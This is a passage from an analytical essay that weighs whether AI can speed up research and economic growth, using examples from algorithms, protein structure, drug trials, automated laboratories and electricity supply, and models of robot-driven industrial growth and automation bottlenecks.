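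The fast Fourier transform takes about N log N operations, and for decades nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI's model proved that it could be reduced very slightly, to (log N)^(1−ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³ (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). The company reduced it much further in November. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new method needs about N√(log N) operations, and that the number of operations cannot grow more slowly than that for any method built only from weighted sums.

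The table gives rough counts for 2²⁰ samples, or about a million, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Direct calculation | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT (1965) | 21 million |
| October 2026 | 21 million, less about six millionths of one operation |
| November 2026 | 4.7 million |

The November method looks 4.5 times as fast as the FFT, but this comparison leaves out constant factors. The formulas show only how the work grows with N, and a method may need many times more operations than its formula suggests. OpenAI's paper gives no constant for the new method. If it is five times that of the FFT, the new method is faster only above about 33 million samples. If it is ten times as large, the new method is faster only above 10³⁰ samples, far more than any computer could store.

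Hardware reduces the gain further. The theorem counts additions and ignores the time spent moving data, but Maier notes that moving data and reading memory take up most of the time in real FFT programs. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) got a larger gain by addressing this problem. In *FlashFFTConv*, they rearranged the FFT to suit graphics chips and made convolution, an operation that some AI models use on long sequences, up to 7.93 times as fast as in a standard software library.

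The November result also includes a lower bound, which is useful to know but limits further progress. It shows that no circuit of this kind can improve on N√(log N) by more than a constant factor.

Faster matrix multiplication would matter more to AI, since AI models spend most of their computing on it. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the November papers rule out any exponent below 2.25. Here too, thezvi quotes a reader who points out that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

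A better algorithm can still speed up research if the calculation was holding researchers back and the algorithm is much faster on problems of the size they work with. Astronomers looking for pulsars, which are fast-spinning dead stars, had 15 years of gamma-ray data but far too little computing power to search it fully. Two of them realised that they could turn the search into a geometry problem that cryptographers had already studied. NASA reports that the new method found a pulsar in ten processor-hours, after the best earlier method had missed it despite using the equivalent of 600 processor-years. Computing was the only obstacle because the data already existed. In an MRI scan, by contrast, the patient lies still for many minutes while the machine collects the data, so even an instant Fourier transform would barely shorten the wait.

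### Proteins

After the October release, the economist Kevin Bryan wrote that an AI company's first priority should be to do the same for medicine and batteries (quoted by thezvi). The closest precedent is AlphaFold2.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Working out one structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2020, biologists had determined about 170,000 protein structures. That year, AlphaFold2 predicted many structures nearly as accurately as experiments could. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

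AlphaFold learned from those 170,000 structures, which biologists had been collecting in a public archive since 1971. It is an example of innovational complementarity in both directions, since decades of laboratory work made the AI possible and the AI then sped up laboratory work. AlphaFold's reliance on this archive may explain why its success has been hard to repeat, since no archive of comparable quality records how thousands of candidate drugs affect the human body.

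Even in its own field, AlphaFold hasn't made experiments unnecessary. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that some were wrong even in parts the program had rated with very high confidence. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Small errors can matter a great deal in drug design, which may depend on the positions of a few atoms where a molecule would attach.

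The larger limit is that researchers can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient. Many drugs bind to their target as intended but fail because the target doesn't drive the disease, or because blocking it does harm elsewhere. Researchers still need animal studies and clinical trials to find that out.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can speed up some of the physical work. In an automated or "self-driving" laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one.

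The best-known example is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its team reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 inorganic compounds that computers had predicted to be stable. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had found no new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements, and that several of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but the laboratory had failed to identify correctly what they made.

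Later work has been more convincing because its measurements were simpler. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that changes a chemical mixture continuously as it flows through a tube and measures it every half-second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. The laboratory collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method.

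In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell parts instead of living cells. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. The improvement is real, but the researchers optimised the process for a single test protein that glows, which makes its yield very easy to measure.

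Both successes involve reactions that are small, quick and easy to measure. Robots let a laboratory run more of them at once, but they don't make cells divide faster, and a two-year battery test still takes two years unless researchers find an early sign that predicts the result.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Clinical trials usually come in three phases. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests it in a much larger group.

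A 2024 review by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in phase 1 trials, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, about 40% had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though the sample was very small. We would expect this pattern if AI had become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but not at predicting which ones cure people.

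The strongest result for a drug that AI helped to discover from the start came in 2025. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial could easily show a smaller effect.

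Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so it is only partly a success for AI.

Other drugs chosen with AI have failed when tested in patients. Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to choose an existing compound, REC-994, as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the improvement, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. More computing couldn't have given Recursion this result sooner, because it had to follow the patients over time.

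### Amdahl's law and the drug timeline

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a fraction p of the time goes to steps that become s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. With p at one-half, even an infinite s only doubles the speed. It is the same kind of limit that weak links place on a whole economy, applied here to the calendar.

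*How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, gives a standard timeline for drug development of 13.5 years from choosing a target to launching a drug. The table shows their figures in years, then the timeline if AI makes discovery instant, and then the timeline if trials also take half as long.

| Stage | Original | Instant discovery | Trials halved too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
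| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests before human trials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical trials, phases 1 to 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9 | 5.75 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing. If every company could do that, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 10.5, so tripling the speed of discovery would make the whole process less than 1.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require all the stages together to take 16 months, which is less time than review and launch alone take in these figures.

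But Amdahl's law describes how long it takes to develop one drug, and companies can develop many at once. The number of new drugs also depends on how often candidates fail. In Paul and colleagues' figures, the chances of passing the three phases and the final review are 54%, 34%, 70% and 91%, so only 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85%, in line with the early record of AI-discovered drugs, would increase this to 18%. If AI could also double the phase 2 rate, 37% would reach patients. The same number of candidates would then produce about three times as many drugs, even if trials took as long as they do now.

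The economist Benjamin Jones makes a more general argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a series of steps, so the effect of AI depends on both how many steps it can do and how well it does them. Suppose a project's effort is spread evenly over ten steps. If AI eliminates the work in five of them, the same staff can finish twice as many projects, which is the same gain as making all ten steps twice as productive. Superhuman performance at a few steps therefore has a limited effect while people still have to do the rest.

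A drug company that no longer needs chemists to refine molecules because AI does it can spend their salaries on more trials, but the money can't make a one-year trial finish in six months. AI may therefore increase the number of new drugs well before it greatly shortens the time each one takes to develop.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much larger gains. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he called a "compressed 21st century". The AI he describes would do everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments, inventing new methods and directing laboratory work, rather than just analysing data.

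Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that a small number of discoveries drive most progress and that many of them could have come much earlier. Biologists first saw the DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool. More and better researchers might have done so much sooner, with little need for faster trials. Such a tool also speeds up many later projects, an effect that an estimate based on one drug's timeline leaves out.

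He also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well. This is partly right, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. For a benefit of a quarter of a standard deviation, a trial with the usual level of reliability needs roughly 250 patients in each group. If the benefit is twice as large, about 64 are enough. AI that predicted which patients would respond could also reduce the number needed, since a trial could leave out the people the drug doesn't help.

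Covid vaccines show how fast trials can go. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received emergency authorisation in the United States in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The vaccine worked so well that 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers were enough to show it. Those cases took only a few months to occur because so many people were catching the virus. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait for healthy people to become ill, however good the drug is.

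Safety testing is harder to speed up than testing for effectiveness. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% sure that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. With 64 patients, they can rule out only side effects that affect more than about one in 20. That risk might be acceptable for an excellent drug against a deadly disease, but not for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

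Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign of benefit instead of the benefit itself. American regulators accepted such a sign in 2021 when they approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. It remained unclear whether the drug helped patients' memory, and the manufacturer abandoned it in 2024. AI could help find more reliable signs, but researchers have to follow patients for years to show that a sign is reliable.

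### Fifty years of faster discovery

The sceptics' best evidence is historical. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, many steps in discovery became much faster. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times as fast. If discovery had been the bottleneck, drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

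Scannell and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that a new drug has to improve on the good ones that already exist and that regulators have become more cautious after each disaster. Scannell and Jim Bosley later argued that the most important factor is how well laboratory tests predict results in people. In their model, a small improvement in the accuracy of these predictions helps as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many molecules.

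This supports the sceptics' view of faster discovery, but it also shows how Amodei could be right. AI that only produces more drug candidates would repeat the experience of the past 50 years. Because most of the waste comes from failures in phase 2, AI would break that pattern if it got much better at predicting what a drug does in people. The phase 2 success rate of about 40% in the 2024 review shows little sign of such an improvement so far, though most of the drugs it covered came from far weaker AI than today's.

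Others doubt that more ideas would do much for growth in any field. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* responds to Amodei's picture of AI as a "country of geniuses" by citing a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who examined more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help a firm grow about as much as before. Growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms alike. EIG suggests these may include the slower spread of ideas between firms and lobbying by large companies.

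Their finding contradicts Bloom and colleagues, who concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Part of the difference may come from using patents to count ideas, since a company can file more patents without having better ideas. But if Fort and colleagues are right, medicine could make many more discoveries and still be slow to use them. AI could also help speed up their use, for instance by recruiting patients and preparing applications to regulators, although it can't decide for the public how much risk a new drug may carry.

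### Too many results to judge

When AI makes results easy to produce, a shortage of people to judge them becomes the bottleneck. This is already happening in fields that need no laboratory. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing a growing number of thin papers on narrow topics.

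The cap didn't stop submissions from growing. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, in Times Higher Education, reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, a record at the time. A limit on each person doesn't prevent growth in the number of people who submit one or two papers each. The cap may still have slowed the increase, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

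In mathematics, computers can take over part of the work of judging results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had a formal version that a computer could check. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to thezvi, the three came from a group of results without Lean proofs. Formal checking would have caught the error, so judging results may well become less of a bottleneck as AI gets better at writing proofs in Lean.

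A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping anyone to understand it. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent essentially all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof with other leading experts and an AI model. If each of the release's 372 groups of results took one specialist a month to absorb, one specialist would need 31 years to absorb them all.

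AI will probably learn to explain its proofs better, but until then, important results can go unnoticed. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication contained, as an intermediate step, an apparent answer to a question about logic circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the company hadn't announced the result. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, came across it while reading the long preprint, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had realised what it meant.

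## From AI to energy, robots and factories

Power stations, houses and chips take materials and physical labour to produce, so AI can raise their output only if its gains in cognitive work carry over to physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough, that this could happen in three stages and end in extremely fast growth. They expect it to start later than an acceleration in AI software and to be slower at first. Robots have improved more slowly than AI systems, and there is less data on physical tasks to train them with. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, whereas building millions of robots would take years.

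### From directing workers to replacing them

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories based on what it saw. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They reach this figure by multiplying gains of twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

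That looks too high. The first two factors come from comparing the best workers and companies with average ones, and some of the best companies are ahead because of equipment or products that others can't get from advice. The last factor assumes that twice as many workers produce twice as much with the same machines. If labour earns 60% of income, as in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, doubling the workforce raises output by only about 50% until there is more equipment. In any case, the gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

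In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories would make the parts and machines needed to reproduce the whole network, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The economy could then manufacture physical labour, and growth could become self-sustaining.

Robots would also have to learn the work from data. *Data-Driven Automation* finds that accumulating data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both can produce runaway growth because each makes the other more useful.

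Davidson and Hadshar call the last stage nanotechnology, meaning atomic-scale machines that can build almost anything. Small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they treat days or weeks as a limit on how fast machines could multiply. These examples show that complex organisms can reproduce quickly, but they are little evidence of whether engineers could make a machine that reproduces quickly and can also build a steelworks.

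### How long a doubling takes

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots controlled by capable AI could at first double in number in about a year, though at one point they say "a few years". One of their two methods uses figures for US manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If everything these manufacturers made were new equipment, they could replace that stock in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

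The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and replaces six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works around the clock and is twice as productive. It would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the factories to build it already exist. Adding the cost of building new factories quickly lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour then shortens it to about one year.

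The arithmetic is easier to see in a general form. Suppose that each dollar of robots and factories produces v dollars of new equipment a year, that owners reinvest a share s of this, and that a fraction d of the stock wears out. The stock then doubles in

0.69 / (s·v − d) years,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table takes v as 0.5, close to the figure for US manufacturing, and d as 0.05.

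| Case | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners reinvest everything | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Owners reinvest half | 20% | 3.5 years |
| Owners reinvest a fifth | 5% | 14 years |
| Everything reinvested, but new equipment takes a year to start work | 31% | 2.2 years |
| Everything reinvested, but new power plants add half to the cost of each factory | 28% | 2.4 years |
| Everything reinvested, but an essential input grows by only 10% a year | 10% | 6.9 years |

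A slow input reduces growth most when nothing can replace it. In the last row, such an input determines the growth rate however productive the factories are. If the economy can pay to build more of the input, as with power plants, growth slows but remains fast.

The limit in the last row may take years to appear. If robots initially use a tenth of the electricity available to them, their numbers can grow at full speed for more than six years before electricity runs short. A few years of rapid growth would therefore not show that the growth could last.

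Growth could also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of a robot to halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on the history of other industries. Suppose the cost halves every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 79% as long as the one before, and 30 of them take less than five years. That would turn 100,000 humanoid robots into about 100 trillion, roughly the number they think 5% of the sunlight reaching the earth could power.

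The five-year figure depends on the strong assumption that factories, mines and power lines become cheaper as quickly as robots do. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any of these could hold back the rest.

### Copying a whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, includes those other industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from every other and how much equipment it holds. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with today's production methods. The table gives his results for factories that run day and night, adding one complication at a time.

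| Assumption added | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing power replace labour at a cost | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to become useful | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

Robots limit growth much less than machinery, metals and construction do, because a $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for general readers, Binder (2026) says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. In his own calculations, however, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, though that is still very fast growth.

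Today's economy couldn't grow at this rate straight away, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition. Machinery output doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential sectors, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With plausible delays and savings, they take four to five years to double and only two to three more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. In Part 3, Binder lets production methods adapt to robots, which shortens the eventual doubling time to between four and eight months.

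All of these figures start from the day when machines can do every job in the economy. A reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder online objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Binder would partly agree, since he regards forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation won't happen. His calculation is most useful for showing that, if full automation did happen, ordinary shortages of materials and machines would probably not hold growth to today's rates.

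### AI revenue and the GATE model

A financial version of the loop is already running, with AI companies' revenue and investors' money paying for more chips. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

Buyers can't get more computing power than suppliers can deliver, though. If spending on chips triples while the supply grows by half, the price of each chip doubles. Higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand, but until they do, much of the extra spending only raises prices.

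Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds this loop into a model of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and software. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. An imaginary planner, who knows how automation will unfold, chooses the level of investment that makes people as well off as possible over time.

In the model, capital costs more the faster it is added. According to the formula in Epoch AI's documentation, adding chips at a rate of 50% of the existing stock per year makes them 3.75 times as expensive as usual, and a rate of 100% makes them ten times as expensive. Adding other capital at a rate of 100% raises its cost by only half.

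Growth is still explosive, with world output rising by 23% in 2027 under the default settings. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider this extremely unlikely but take the general pattern seriously. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks.

They then add three frictions: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to others. With all three, when AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is 12% a year, about as fast as in the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

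In GATE, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61 by default, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Potlogea and Ho report that even much stronger bottlenecks usually don't prevent the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti's formula helps explain the effect of σ in GATE. The table shows how many times larger the economy could become if AI supplied unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and none for the rest, once other capital had caught up.

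| σ | Workers stay in their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17, the lowest GATE allows | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| 0.61, the default | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.83, the highest | 5.9 | 8.5 |

At the default σ, an economy growing by 20% a year would use up even the larger gain in about five years. Growth lasts longer in GATE because AI keeps taking over new tasks and, by assumption, will eventually do all of them if there is enough computing power. This assumption contributes more to explosive growth than any particular value of σ.

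GATE lets AI do physical tasks without any robots, which overstates what AI can do and is the model's main weakness as a guide to factories. The model also understates AI's impact by leaving out its effect on research outside computing.

The model's investment figures are another reason for caution. GATE's planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, some 60 times the total investment of the five technology companies. Allowing for the doubts about research profits and automation cuts the planner's initial spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that automation is too easy in GATE, and they accept that investors may have noticed something the model leaves out.

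### Electricity, permits and robots in 2026

Electricity is a good test of the chain because Binder expects it to be the slowest essential sector and AI companies already need much more of it. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA, while total use worldwide grew by 3%. At 17% a year, their consumption would double in about four and a half years. In the United States, data centres accounted for roughly half of the growth in electricity demand in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*.

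The world's total electricity supply is growing far more slowly than in Binder's transition. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026. At that rate, demand doubles in about 20 years instead of four or five. This doesn't contradict his model, which begins with full automation.

A surge in investment has not yet changed the outlook much either. In the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the central forecast for data-centre electricity use in 2030 remains close to the one from a year earlier. The agency blames shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and chip packaging. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that investment in removing these bottlenecks could push demand above the forecast after 2030, which suggests that Rosenberg's mechanism is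 at work but takes years.

Permits and grid connections are a constraint that AI hasn't removed. Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges* quotes the IEA as saying that the number of proposed data centres is straining planning and regulatory systems and holding up approvals. Worldwide, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects connect in the near term. Much of the delay therefore comes from how people run the grid, and regulators could shorten it without waiting for new transmission lines.

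Some American developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA estimate that such plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But the plants need gas turbines, which are also scarce.

AI has eased the shortage a little by reducing how much power data centres need. In 2016 Google DeepMind reported that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by up to 40%, and the site's total energy overhead, which includes cooling, by 15%. If that overhead adds 12% to the electricity the computers use, the saving is about 1.6% of the site's total. Demand growing by 17% a year would offset a saving of that size in about five weeks.

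Robots are spreading slowly too. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, and at that rate the number would double in eight years. Davidson and Hadshar found that companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by 2025. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand were extremely strong. Even the lower figure is more than 50 times the total built by 2025.

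Few companies want a humanoid robot that can't yet do most of the work. Price is probably not the obstacle, since Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. We therefore can't infer much from past sales about how fast production would grow if AI learned to control robots well.

### Resources, delays and demand

Limited land and ore are one reason sceptics doubt that such growth could last, even with capable robots. Binder finds that poorer metal deposits would barely slow growth over the first several doublings, because mining makes up only about 1% of US output. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of equipment would largely exhaust it. Switching to solar or nuclear power lengthens his estimated doubling time from about 0.9 years to around 1.5. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader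 pointed out that the solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the actual doubling time could be longer.

The supply of land is fixed, and there is no equivalent of mining poorer deposits or substituting batteries. *GATE* includes a fixed input but gives it no weight by default. If a fixed input had a weight of 10% in the earlier example of robot factories, with a σ of 1, then after a thousandfold expansion each dollar of equipment would produce half as much and growth would fall from 45% to 20% a year. A fixed input that is easy to economise on therefore matters little for a long time, but it matters much sooner if σ is well below 1.

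Adjustment costs are a stronger objection. In Binder's model, the automated economy would double in about a year and a half even if buildings took two years to become useful. But the model uses averages for broad industries, and the worst delays in practice come from specific products such as turbines or lithography machines. Another reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that his tables might not show a shortage within a larger sector. A product that accounts for a small share of cost can still limit production if it is essential and hard to replace.

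There may also be tasks that robots can't do. Binder answers that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other tasks could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if people are able and willing to retrain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that at least one essential physical task can't be automated at any finite cost, so in its model people remain necessary even with unlimited computing power. We can't tell from either argument whether such a task exists.

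The remaining objection is that nobody would buy so much; one commenter on Binder's series asked who would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is plenty of unmet demand to begin with. By his figures, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months and grow tenfold in about five and a half years. Further growth would then depend on new kinds of goods, or on governments and companies that wanted more factories for their own sake. Other commenters suggested arms races, which could sustain demand because they have no natural limit on spending, but few people would count them as a gain in living standards.

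## Whether automation outruns the remaining bottlenecks

Binder's calculations start from the day when machines can do every job. Before then, people still do some essential tasks, which limit output more and more as AI labour becomes more abundant. But AI also keeps taking over tasks, and Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

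### How fast is fast enough

AI's influence on output is reflected in its cost share, the fraction of spending on human and artificial labour that goes to AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's cost share equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. An input with a tiny cost share therefore has little effect on output, however plentiful it is.

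With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, AI's cost share always equals the automation share (f). With a σ below 1, it also depends on X, the amount of AI labour for each unit of human labour:

AI's cost share / people's cost share = [f/(1 − f)]^(1/σ) · X^(−(1−σ)/σ).

More AI labour reduces AI's share because the tasks AI does become cheap, while automating more tasks increases it. The two effects cancel when the ratio of human-only to automated tasks falls by (1 − σ)% for each 1% rise in AI labour relative to human labour. Davidson and co-authors' condition requires automation to be at least this fast. If it is slower, AI labour gradually loses its influence.

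Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour, and AI does half of the tasks at the start. The ratio of tasks done by humans to tasks done by AI then starts at 1, and it has to fall by about 29% a year for automation to keep up with the remaining bottlenecks. A lower σ requires faster automation.

| σ | Yearly fall in the ratio | Tasks automated after 5 years | After 10 years |
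| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 38% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 85% | 97% |
| 0.61 | 24% | 79% | 94% |

The next table compares three paths with σ at 0.5: automation keeps the required pace, stops at two-thirds of tasks after two years, or never goes beyond half. Each entry gives output as a multiple of its starting level, with AI's cost share in brackets.

| Year | Keeps pace | Stops at two-thirds | Stays at half |
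| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 1 | 1.5 (50%) | 1.5 (50%) | 1.3 (33%) |
| 2 | 2.3 (50%) | 2.3 (50%) | 1.6 (20%) |
| 3 | 3.7 (50%) | 3.0 (33%) | 1.8 (11%) |
| 5 | 11 (50%) | 4.0 (11%) | 1.9 (3%) |
| 10 | 272 (50%) | 4.5 (0.4%) | 2.0 (0.1%) |

AI labour grows a thousandfold over the ten years in all three cases, so the huge differences in output come entirely from automation.

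The 13% threshold for explosive growth assumed a σ of 1. With a lower σ, roughly the same threshold applies to AI's cost share instead of its share of tasks. In the table, if automation stays at half of tasks, the cost share falls below 13% in the third year. The feedback loop is strong enough for explosive growth at first but then fades, even though AI labour still doubles every year.

### Keeping up with an acceleration

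The required speed of automation depends on how fast AI labour grows. With σ at 0.5, if AI labour grew tenfold a year instead of doubling, AI would have to do 99.7% of tasks after five years. An acceleration therefore raises the speed of automation needed to sustain it.

Automation could outrun the remaining bottlenecks if its pace depends mainly on how good AI is, as Tadepalli assumes in his model of AI research. Better technology then automates more tasks, and faster progress automates them sooner. But if the pace depends on how long companies take to reorganise or regulators take to approve new methods, AI might take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If the share of tasks that only humans can do fell by a steady 29% a year, then at a σ of 0.5 output could eventually no more than double each year, however fast AI labour grew, so growth would be extraordinary but would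 not keep accelerating.

Jones and Tonetti's estimates for US private business since 1950 imply that the ratio of human to automated tasks fell by about 3% a year, a tenth of the speed in the example. These estimates are rough, but even with a large error, past automation would still be much slower than in the example.

Inside AI companies, automation has recently been far faster. Anthropic's automation index rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, which means the ratio fell by at least 97%. Over roughly the same period, the share of OpenAI's research computing power going to AI coding rose 100-fold. If that means 100 times as much AI labour, the ratio had to fall by 90% with a σ of 0.5, or 96% with a σ of 0.3, for automation to keep pace. This comparison is crude because it combines figures from two companies, but it gives no sign that automation fell behind.

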